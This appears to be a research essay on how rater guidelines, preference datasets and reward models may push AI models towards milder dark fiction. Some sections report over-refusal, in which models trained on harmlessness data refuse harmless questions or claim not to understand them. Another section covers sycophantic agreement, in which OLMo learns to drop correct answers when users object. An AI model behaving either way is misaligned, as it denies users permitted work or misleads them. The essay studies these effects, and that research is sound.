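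Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, adapted part of OpenAI's guidance but left out harm. Raters used an eight-point scale to show which of two chatbot responses was more helpful, meaning "whatever answer you personally find more useful". A rater who dislikes cruelty could follow this instruction exactly by choosing the gentler of two torture scenes. The rater would then have produced a helpfulness label without judging harm.

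| Guidance | Mention of fiction | Depiction and endorsement | Left to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | As a sample task: a story about a wise frog | Partly separate: promoting violence is harmful, depicting it on request is not | How to weigh harm against help |
| InstructGPT, toxicity test | None | Not separate: toxic wording counts, whoever speaks it | How toxic and how plausible each text is |
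| Anthropic crowdworkers | None in the examples of harm | No stated distinction | Almost everything |
| Llama 2 | As a way of disguising harmful requests | Separate for crime, but not for abuse or sex | Whether harm to a character counts |
| Lambert | As a sample task: a talk between Harry Potter and Hermione | No distinction, because harm is not a criterion | Which response is more useful |

### How far people agree on what is disturbing

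If raters' feelings about dark scenes differed at random, much of the effect would cancel out across thousands of labels, but the effect of a shared bias would remain. Studies of trigger warnings, which are notes that tell readers in advance about content that may distress some of them, offer some evidence about whether people share such a bias, because these studies ask people to judge fiction.

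Much of this research comes from the Webis group, a network of German university researchers. For *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (2023), Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues collected nearly eight million stories from Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction website. The stories' writers had put warnings on about half of them. These writers presumably didn't think their stories were worse for needing a warning, since they wrote and published them. Judging a scene disturbing is therefore different from judging it bad, although a harmlessness label can easily merge the two.

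For *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues took 4,135 five-sentence passages from this collection. Three people judged whether each passage needed a particular warning, such as one for death, violence or racism. They worked from a written definition and two examples, and had to imagine being someone who had suffered from what the warning covered and wanted to be warned about it.

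Even so, they agreed only modestly. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 overall, ranging from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 1,901 passages that at least one person flagged, all three flagged only 353 (19%). One of the three people judging violence flagged 9% of the passages, while the other two each flagged 25%.

The annotators tended to agree about heavy slurs and very graphic descriptions. They disagreed more about fantasy and science fiction. Two of the three flagged a passage about a diseased town whose inhabitants had turned to cannibalism. All three flagged a description of hell that included burning flesh and skinned slaves, but the researchers remark that some readers might find it enticing. The same mismatch could arise between a user who asks for a torture scene and a rater who doesn't want to read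 one.

The low agreement is only weak evidence against a shared tendency. These annotators decided whether a single passage crossed a threshold, whereas a preference rater compares two responses to the same prompt. Three people could disagree about whether the torture scene needs a warning but all agree that the humming torturer is more disturbing than the hesitant one. If they also treated "more disturbing" as "more harmful", they would all rate the version with the humming torturer as more harmful.

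More precise guidelines might help raters agree. Researchers distinguish between descriptive guidelines, which ask for the rater's own judgement, and prescriptive ones, which give the rater a rule to apply. Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, compared the two on 10,000 passages. The descriptive versions asked the rater to imagine having experienced abuse, personally or through relatives, and to decide whether a passage needed a warning. The prescriptive version replaced the imagined experience with a list of behaviours to look for, which for emotional abuse included humiliation, gaslighting and isolating someone socially.

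Agreement was much higher with the prescriptive version for emotional, physical and sexual abuse alike, by 3.4 to 5.8 standard deviations. But the raters were all a single language model, Flan-T5, which Heineking prompted to answer as people with ten different demographic profiles. The result shows that the model's answers varied less between profiles when it had a checklist. Heineking leaves the test on people for future work, and cites earlier research which found that such profiles don't reliably reproduce human judgements.

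Higher agreement among raters would not necessarily help dark fiction. Raters can easily answer yes when a checklist item is whether the torture scene contains acts of abuse, because depiction is enough. If a developer counted every yes against the response, more consistent raters would penalise the scene more consistently. A useful rule for fiction would have to specify how raters should treat cruelty that a user has requested, as the InstructGPT evaluation instructions did.

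Research on images suggests what raters rely on when guidelines don't cover a case. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, studied 637 people who rated the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images, all from prompts intended to produce unsafe ones. Fear was the emotion raters mentioned most often in their 5,372 comments, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images. The next largest group concerned images deemed not harmful, so raters could find an image frightening without thinking it harmful. They also judged the images to be more harmful to other people than to themselves. A rater unmoved by a torture scene in fiction might likewise mark it down out of concern for an imagined reader, even though the actual reader had asked for it.

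The researchers also argue that moral disgust influenced judgements in ways the guidelines did not anticipate, but this is less certain. They used GPT-4o to sort the comments by moral theme, and in a separate test it identified the disgust-related theme poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 (1 would mean no errors). People also commented on only about one in six of the images they rated, and those who did may have had stronger reactions than the rest.

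### What developers now publish

The companies' current public norms are much friendlier to dark fiction than most of the older guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec includes creative work among the contexts where erotica and extreme gore can be appropriate. According to thezvi's summary of the February 2025 version, it also permits changes to erotic or gory text that the user supplies, so a novelist could paste in a gory chapter and ask for a revision. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users the freedom to "explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about real violence, the company wrote that it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional from potentially dangerous talk of violence.

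These provisions mostly concern what content is allowed. Tone falls under the Spec's order of authority, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Some rules, mainly those on serious real-world harm, are fixed, while others are defaults that users can change. Tone and style are among the easiest defaults to change because a user can do so implicitly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user's request to be roasted generally outweighs a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

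By the same logic, a request for a torturer who enjoys his work should outweigh any default towards warmth, and making him remorseful would go against the Spec. A request for "something dark" gives the model less direction, so the response depends more on the default, which OpenAI describes as the assistant's "best guess". A mild response might be a poor guess about what the user wanted.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more direct about excessive caution. It lists refusing to engage with fiction as a familiar failing, along with needless caveats and unrequested moralising. It also has Claude weigh the value of creative work against the chance that a realistic portrayal of a crime will give somebody usable information. This concern about enabling harm might justify leaving the name of a poison out of a murder scene, but it isn't a reason to make the murderer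 remorseful.

Both documents state what their companies intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Spec. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It also gives two reasons for the gap that time alone will not remove: training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A model that learned to avoid dark language when it was meant to avoid harm would be an example, although OpenAI does not mention fiction here.

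The public norms therefore make deliberate policy a less likely explanation when current models write mild dark fiction, at least if the user's request was clear, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI says the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions, and developers have published few of the working guidelines their raters use. Those guidelines might be stricter than the public document, or a model might still reflect labels made under older rules.

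### When a model does the rating

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do. In the basic method, which *Constitutional AI* described in 2022, a model reads a written principle and two responses, then chooses the response that fits the principle better. Anthropic says that Claude uses the current constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's safe-completion method for GPT-5 also relies on written policies.

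The wording of a published norm can affect training more directly when the rater is an AI. A contractor might skim a long handbook and forget its paragraph on fiction, but a developer can include that paragraph in an AI rater's prompt for every comparison. The AI rater still has to judge what counts as harmful or gratuitous in a particular scene. It does so using tendencies from its own training rather than a person's taste, and those tendencies may already include an aversion to dark material.

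In the trigger-warning research, Wiegmann and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructions structured like those for the human annotators. The models flagged passages more often than smaller classifiers trained on the human votes, by an average of 9 to 49 percentage points. The researchers suggest that training to avoid harm may be the reason, but they did not test this. If they are right, one generation of models could pass its sensitivity on to the next through the labels it produces.

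The six models date from 2024 or earlier and were instructed to think of a vulnerable reader. A current model that has just read Anthropic's warning about overcaution might judge quite differently. A developer could test this cheaply by showing its AI rater many pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the torturer enjoys himself. The rater would judge each pair with and without the passage on fiction in its instructions, and the developer would count how often it preferred the gentler scene.

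The earlier human raters' instructions alone don't allow a comparable test. Anthropic's crowdworkers were free to treat their own distaste as a sign of harm, while InstructGPT's contractors had less reason to do so. Finding out whether either group marked down dark stories would require knowing which responses they chose and whether they saw many such stories.

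## Preference data: what the labelled examples contain

Anthropic published the crowdworkers' comparisons from Bai and colleagues' study, so outsiders can check which replies the workers preferred. Fiction is not among the main topics of the harmlessness comparisons, and a newer safety dataset probably contains little of it. By contrast, the data for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, include tens of thousands of stories, but most of the preference pairs either contrast a stronger model's reply with a weaker model's or reflect an AI's judgment of quality.

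### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's dataset, which other developers have used to train more than 200 models. The only topic they found in both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves was the conversation itself, with words such as "human", "assistant" and "help". The helpfulness half has a lot about cooking, history and holidays, while slurs and words about crime are much more common in the harmlessness half.

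To find out what the crowdworkers considered harmful, the researchers grouped the red-teaming prompts by similarity into ten clusters: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant prompts. None of the clusters is for fiction. The method puts every prompt into some cluster, so these could include a few requests for stories. But the examples from the violence cluster are questions such as "how can i make other people feel pain?" and don't mention stories.

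The researchers sorted the prompts, not the rejected replies, by topic. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the topic alone can't explain why one was rejected. If a worker asks how to rob a gas station, both replies are probably about robbery, and the label reflects some difference between them.

The researchers also read 4,200 of the preferred replies, a tenth of the harmlessness half. Only 11.8% were what the dataset was meant to reward, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. In another 44.5%, the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the researchers think they were preferred only because the alternative was worse. These categories are rough, because when the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two sets of labels matched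 only moderately on individual cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The overall shares barely changed.

If the sample is representative, workers preferred a harmful reply in about 18,000 of the 42,000 pairs. These pairs are the most likely to affect tone, because the model often complied in both replies and the worker chose between a bad reply and a worse one. But it can be hard to tell why the worker chose as they did. In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of killing another homeless person. The rejected reply gives more help with the scheme and adds a second killing, so the worker could have been objecting to harm, darkness, or both.

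### What small models learned from it

The researchers trained three models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on either the helpfulness half alone or the full dataset. They chose these older models because they had little or no earlier safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied DPO.

They then asked the models harmless questions that look like dangerous ones, from a test called XSTest. When trained on the helpfulness data alone, all three models refused about 0.1% of these questions. When trained on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 34%, OPT 26% and Pythia 16%. In many of these "refusals", the model claimed not to understand the question. The researchers suggest that the models learned this from the failed replies among the preferred ones.

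One question was how Skynet, the fictional AI in the *Terminator* films, wiped out humanity. In the published examples, GPT-2 trained on helpfulness data attempted an answer, while GPT-2 trained on the full dataset responded that it didn't understand. However, Pythia trained on the full dataset also responded that it didn't understand when asked how to terminate a contract, so the fictional subject may not have affected GPT-2's response.

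Another of their tests is closer to tone. The models continued each sentence opening from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. When the opening was already toxic, GPT-2 trained on helpfulness data had a 54% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in those 25 attempts. Training on the full dataset reduced this to 16%. Toxicity also fell in the other two models, but by less. Some of the reduction may come from models apologising instead of continuing the text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the preference labels from that of first imitating the preferred replies. Still, the results suggest that harmlessness data containing little fiction can change how a model continues text.

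The audit also found that models seem to learn a shortcut, refusing prompts because they mention certain social groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half of the data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness half. When asked harmless questions about social groups, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". The researchers then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, about 4% of the data. GPT-2's refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 34% to 23% and OPT's from 26% to 21%, but Pythia's rose slightly.

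A word like "torture" could become linked to refusal in the same way, though that would affect whether a model agrees to write dark fiction rather than the tone of what it writes. These models are also much smaller than current assistants, which are probably better at distinguishing a novel from a threat.

### Nineteen categories of harm

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. Language models wrote 78% of the questions, following instructions to make them harmful, and other models wrote the answers. GPT-4 proposed a label for each pair and explained its reasoning, and a human annotator then decided. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 19 categories, which include violence, cybercrime, psychological harm and animal abuse. Separately, annotators compared two answers to the same question, once for helpfulness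 and once for harmlessness.

Most of the definitions concern acts in the real world. Violence, for example, means harming or intimidating individuals or groups, so the torture of a fictional prisoner arguably doesn't count. Only the copyright definition mentions literature. The researchers graded unsafe pairs as minor, moderate or severe, and they list film, television and video game rating systems among their inspirations. Those systems rate fiction by what it shows, but the dataset's severity levels depend on consequences, such as the number of casualties.

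Other parts of the guidance could apply to a story. One of its examples of an unsafe answer is a list of swear words that the user had asked for. Psychological harm covers actions that lead to emotional distress, which disturbing fiction might cause. The annotators' definition of sexual content concerned illegal or non-consensual conduct, but GPT-4's was "Inappropriate or explicit sexual material", which could include any explicit love scene. An annotator who saw the torture scene could have justified either label.

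Few annotators are likely to have come across dark fiction. Their handbook gives creative writing as an example of a question that is too subjective to mark, and they had a button for withdrawing unsuitable pairs. Leaving out stories makes sense if nobody can agree which is better, but it also removes the pairs that could teach a model that a grim story is not dangerous. Some stories may have stayed in, because the handbook also explains how to judge the accuracy of creative writing.

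Neither dataset contains many stories, so a model trained on either has few examples from which to learn to treat dark language differently in fiction. The audit's results on social groups suggest that small models can learn rules that are too broad. Researchers could test whether this happens with fiction by adding grim but harmless stories to the data, labelling them as acceptable, and checking whether the trained model's other stories become darker.

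### Elias and the lighthouse

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo 3 model, so researchers can search it for the origins of the model's stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) first gave the prompt "Write a story" and four slight variations to OLMo 7B Thinking and three commercial models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), using each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

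The researchers chose these words because they were common in the generated stories, which partly explains the high percentage. Comparing the stories with other texts is more informative. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but only 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels. It is also rare in OLMo 3's pretraining data. In the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data, it occurs 52.7 times per million words, well above the rate in the novels but still about 46 times lower than in the generated stories.

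A classifier found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and fewer than 4% of them contained any of the 11 words. The true number of stories may be considerably lower, since only 75% of the passages that the classifier identified as fiction in a test really were fiction. The stories were spread across the stages as follows:

| Stage of the data | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
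|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO, preferred responses only | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The percentages describe the training data, not what OLMo wrote after each stage. They rise partly because the stages draw on different sources. About 337 of the 370 matching stories in the reinforcement learning data appear to come from a set of instruction-following tasks. These tasks test whether a response obeys the user's constraints, which has little to do with how safe the story is.

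### Do models prefer the safest stories?

Hamilton and Mimno found that the stories in the post-training data include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as several topics that often included adult content or crude humour. Most of the stories are not about lighthouses. It surprised them that OLMo 3 doesn't typically write such material. They suggest that alignment may teach models to prefer the "safest" (for work) stories they encounter, but leave this for future work to test. If they are right, something close to a learned aversion would help explain why OLMo 3 writes about lighthouse keepers.

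Consistent with this idea, the source in their data with the highest share of stories containing one of the 11 words is derived from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. The share is 22.8%, but that is only about 23 of the source's 101 stories.

The contrast between the data and the output is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody asked the four models for adult content. About three quarters of the stories in the data derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The people who got adult fan fiction there had presumably asked for it. A model that learned perfectly from these conversations would write adult fan fiction on request, but even without any aversion it might write something different for a user who typed only "Write a story". A fairer test would give OLMo the original requests and compare its stories with those in the data.

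SFT data account for 87% of the stories, and SFT involves no preference labels. If preference training favours the safest stories, the evidence would be in the much smaller set of DPO stories. Even OLMo 3's base model was trained on some assistant-style text, since the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes adding instruction data and model-written reasoning late in pretraining.

In the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred responses, but DPO learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected stories, the labels would do little to encourage them. If the rejected stories were darker, the labels could discourage darkness even if the preferred stories were only averagely mild. The rejected responses may matter more than the preferred ones. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on pairs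 of mathematical answers and found that it did slightly better if the rejected answer was wrong, whether or not the preferred one was right. The difference was only about half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence even for mathematics, and weaker for stories.

Counting the 11 words is also of little use for judging tone. A lighthouse is a good setting for a horror story, and "lighthouse" is counted the same way whether the keeper saves a ship or wrecks it.

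### Who made OLMo's preference pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3's 7B Instruct model. For 125,000 of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so nobody compared the two. This method, called delta learning, assumes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between a stronger and a weaker model's responses. For another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from those of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were conversations with several turns.

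In the delta learning pairs, a response won because of which model wrote it, regardless of how dark it was. GPT-4.1 judged the other half for quality, though it may have rated milder stories higher. So if DPO on this data makes OLMo's fiction milder, harmlessness labels are not the direct cause. This also applies to the emotional changes that Li and colleagues traced across OLMo's training stages, if their 32B models used similar pairs. The Thinking model that wrote stories for Hamilton and Mimno may also have had a somewhat different training recipe.

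The pairs can still teach a trait that nobody chose. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then changes its answer when the user objects. OLMo did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The researchers searched the DPO data and found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer.

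The cause seems to be a difference between the two teachers. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the same pairs reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Training OLMo to imitate the preferred responses without the rejected ones raised sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did.

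The same could happen with dark fiction. If Qwen3-32B wrote torturers with a conscience more often than Qwen3-0.6B did, OLMo might learn to do so too, even from pairs that mostly have nothing to do with torture. If the larger model did this in 60% of scenes and the smaller one in 20%, the logarithm of the ratio would be 1.1, compared with 3.1 for sycophancy, so the effect would probably be smaller. If instead the smaller model wrote vague, harmless villains and the larger one wrote convincing sadists, the same training would make OLMo's fiction darker.

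Using many teachers seems to dilute such effects. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, an earlier model whose preference pairs all came from a GPT judge, and found that its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When they replaced those pairs with new ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used three models to write preferred responses and three others to write rejected ones, to make it harder for the student to rely only on irrelevant features.

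Harmlessness labels could still affect OLMo indirectly. Alibaba and OpenAI probably trained Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 to avoid harm, and if that training also made the models favour mild fiction, OLMo could inherit the preference. To test this, researchers would need two versions of the same teacher, only one of them trained on harmlessness labels. Each version would write the preferred responses used to train a separate copy of OLMo, and the researchers could then ask both copies for the torture scene.

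## Reward models: what they score up and down

The public preference data contain few dark stories, so a reward model trained on them has to score such stories by extending what it learned from other text. Researchers can observe these scores because a reward model scores any response, including kinds that no rater saw. Open reward models give violent words very low scores in answer to one question and higher scores in answer to another, so any penalty on darkness seems to depend at least partly on the prompt. It is less clear whether a penalty remains when the prompt asks for a dark story. Researchers have scored single words, ordinary stories and features such as length, but none of these studies compared a mild and a dark version of the same scene.

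### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3 family. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the best model of the smallest size.

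The researchers checked whether the scores followed the words' emotional tone by using two word lists that experts had rated as positive or negative. Positive words tended to score higher on both lists. In eight of the ten models, the scores also varied more with the degree of positive feeling than with the degree of negative feeling. A link between sentiment and score is expected here, because an unpleasant word like "murder" is also a wrong answer to this question.

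Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words such as "murderers", "massacres", "killers" and "Hitler", along with slurs and words for sexual violence. "Pathologist" scored almost as low as "killers". Pathologists don't hurt anyone, but the word often appears near mentions of corpses, so the model may have penalised it by association, which would also lower the score of a harmless horror story. However, this is one word out of 256,000 and might be a fluke.

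The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse". The researchers see traces of a helpfulness objective in this model and of a harmlessness objective in the first. If they are right, harmlessness labels can lead a reward model to give violent words markedly low scores, as the hypothesis requires.

But the two models also have different base models. Across all ten models, the researchers found that the choice of base model helped to explain which ones ranked tokens alike, even after accounting for leaderboard position. They also warn that developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to trace a particular behaviour to a particular choice. And a model that ranks code last may still give violent words low scores. The Llama-based model gave "raping" −10.68, not far above its minimum of −11.43. A request for a torture scene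 doesn't involve a choice between cruelty and code such as ".assertFalse", so the lowest-ranked tokens are little evidence of how this model would score a cruel scene against a gentle one.

### Asking for the worst thing

The researchers also asked the models for the worst thing ever. Negative words now tended to score higher than positive ones. The words that gained most from the change of question included "murder", "war", "torture", "cruelty" and "despair". Even in the Gemma-based model, which had put killers and massacres at the bottom of its first ranking, the words with the largest gains included "murder", "torment", "brutality" and "anguish".

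This reversal counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a reward model marks down dark words wherever they appear. It doesn't rule out a smaller fixed penalty. "Murder" is a much better answer to the second question than to the first, and that improvement could raise its score by more than the penalty lowers it.

Scores for one-word answers don't settle how a reward model would score stories. A one-word answer either fits the question or doesn't, and "murder" has no softened form that the model could score higher. A scene can fit the request and still be softer than the user wanted. A torturer whose hands shake with remorse is still torturing somebody, so the scene would earn most of the credit for doing as the user asked. Even a small penalty on darkness could then be enough to make it score higher than a darker version.

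Many tokens scored badly under both questions. This would suggest a fixed penalty if the tokens were good answers to one of the questions, but most were not. The lowest combined scores went largely to code, obscenities, sexual words, slurs and the names of social groups, including "homosexual" and "Jews". The name of a social group would not be a good answer to either question, but the researchers argue that these scores reflect a bias the models learned from harmlessness training, in which such words appear mostly in rejected replies.

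The more telling cases are words that should have scored high as answers to the question about the worst thing ever but still had very low combined scores. These included "raping" in two of the ten models and "molest" in another. Some models may therefore penalize words for sexual violence partly regardless of context. In the Gemma-based model, no word for killing or torture was among the 20 lowest combined scores, so in that model at least, the low scores for violence depended heavily on the question.

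The researchers then used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of more than one token. For the one-word question about the worst thing, the best answers it found in the Gemma-based model were "regret" (4.6) and "despair" (3.4), with some stray punctuation. The best answers about the greatest thing scored above 9. This gap doesn't establish a penalty on gloom, because it could come from a part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, which has no effect on training.

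When Christian and colleagues dropped the one-word limit and asked for the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring strings was an evasive, garbled statement that the matter is debated and cannot be measured. They suggest that this might reflect "a general avoidance of negative sentiments", even where such sentiments would be appropriate. A scene that cuts away before the torture starts may score well too. But evasive answers also scored well when the question was about the best thing ever, so the models were partly rewarding caution about a matter of opinion, which has no obvious equivalent in a story.

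### Do the models go further than people?

Most people would also put murder near the bottom of a list of great things, so a reward model that only reproduced their ranking would be accurate. The researchers therefore compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see a pair of items, which can be things, people or concepts, and choose which to rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million such choices about roughly 7,500 items. The models' rankings resembled the volunteers' only moderately, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They resembled one another more closely, at 0.55.

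Sex was one of the largest disagreements between the volunteers and the models. The volunteers ranked "Human sexual activity" about 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th on average. The darkest item on the list was the Holocaust, which the volunteers ranked last and most of the models ranked substantially higher. Since an item in last place can only move up, this doesn't show that the models are lenient about atrocities. But the models were most clearly harsher than people about sex, so an assistant trained on such scores might be more averse to sexual content than to dark content.

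The models also gave higher scores to more common words. After the researchers adjusted for sentiment, this held in eight of the ten models for the question about the worst thing, but in only two for the question about the best. Typicality bias predicts this kind of preference, and the researchers suggest it may contribute to the generic writing of finished assistants.

### Whole stories

Two benchmarks test reward models on longer creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators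 agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the annotators' choice the higher score. Four of the models tested were sequence classifiers, the ordinary kind that reads a response and returns a number. They averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The other three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. The best of these reached 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones, but the three averaged about 65% across both languages.

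| Reward model | Type | All English pairs | English fiction | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 33.9% | 54.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 62.9% | 55.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 33.9% | 53.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 58.6% | 71.7% |
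| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 89.6% | 86.4% |

AceMath and the larger Skywork model have identical English results in every genre, which is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the classifiers' average only to 53.5%.

Accuracy varied widely by genre, from 18.2% for AceMath on Chinese poetry to 92% for the best generative model on English poetry. Some of this variation is probably noise from small samples. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs, so 18.2% would be two right out of 11. Similarly, 92% could be 23 out of 25.

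The benchmark reports results for eight broad genres, none of which is horror, tragedy or crime. A horror story would presumably count as fiction, where the classifiers' results ranged from poor to mediocre. But accuracy near 50% only means that a model's scores had little to do with the annotators' preferences. The model could heavily penalise dark stories, or ignore darkness completely, and still get half the pairs right.

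Accuracy well below 50% would be more informative. In a typical English pair, the better text scored 3, for genuinely creative writing, and the other scored 2, for competent but predictable writing. A reward model with 33.9% accuracy scores the predictable story higher about two times in three, and training an assistant on those scores should make its fiction more conventional. That would support general flattening more than an aversion to darkness. But the figure is weak evidence even for flattening, because one of the two models with this accuracy was built to judge mathematics and the other's result may be a copy.

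Language models also wrote every story in the benchmark. If those models tend to soften dark scenes, few pairs would contain a convincing torturer for a reward model to penalise.

Stories written by people avoid this problem. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users respond to prompts and vote for the stories they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. Their votes differ by at least 25%, and the more popular story was posted later, so it didn't win simply by being visible for longer. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length.

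The most accurate general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time. Ordinary reward models trained on 43,827 earlier pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Adding written reasoning to generative reward models lowered their accuracy to 72%, though the results in *Beyond Correctness* might suggest that reasoning would raise it. The two studies used different models and different kinds of text, so the conflict may have several causes. But a reward model that returns only a number can evidently learn something about readers' taste in fiction if readers supply its training labels. The classifiers in the ByteDance study may therefore have done poorly more because of their training data than because of their design.

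Even so, this preference carried over only weakly to new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 of the prompts, and one of the researchers' reward models picked the best and worst for each. Crowdworkers chose the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

Voters on the forum did not always reject dark material. In the 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read, one winning story was about a woman and her powerful captor, called "Decimator". They describe it as playing with dark themes, with humour between edgy and obscene. This is only one story, and voters may have chosen it for the humour. The study doesn't report separate results for dark stories, so it can't show whether a reward model trained on these votes scores them fairly.

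### Changing one feature at a time

A fair test of whether reward models penalize darkness needs pairs of stories that differ only in how dark they are. If a benchmark used dark and mild stories by different writers, the dark ones might score lower because they were longer, clumsier or full of swearing.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give a method for making such pairs with a language model. The obvious approach is to have the model rewrite each response so that one feature changes, and then compare the scores before and after. But language models rarely change only one thing. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typing errors while it rewrites, so a comparison with the original would measure the corrections too. The researchers' solution is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and the comparison is between the two rewrites:

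effect of the feature = average of [r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite)]

This is the form for responses that had the feature to begin with. If they lacked it, the subtraction runs the other way.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a frightening but roughly written torture scene. A language model then makes the torturer remorseful and tidies the prose, and the score rises to 3.5. Either change could have raised it. To separate them, a second rewrite restores the torturer's enjoyment but keeps the tidier prose, and this version gets 3. The remorse therefore added only half a point, and the tidying added one. Half a point is still a lot in training. At β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal solution would multiply the odds of the remorseful scene against the cruel one by about 148.

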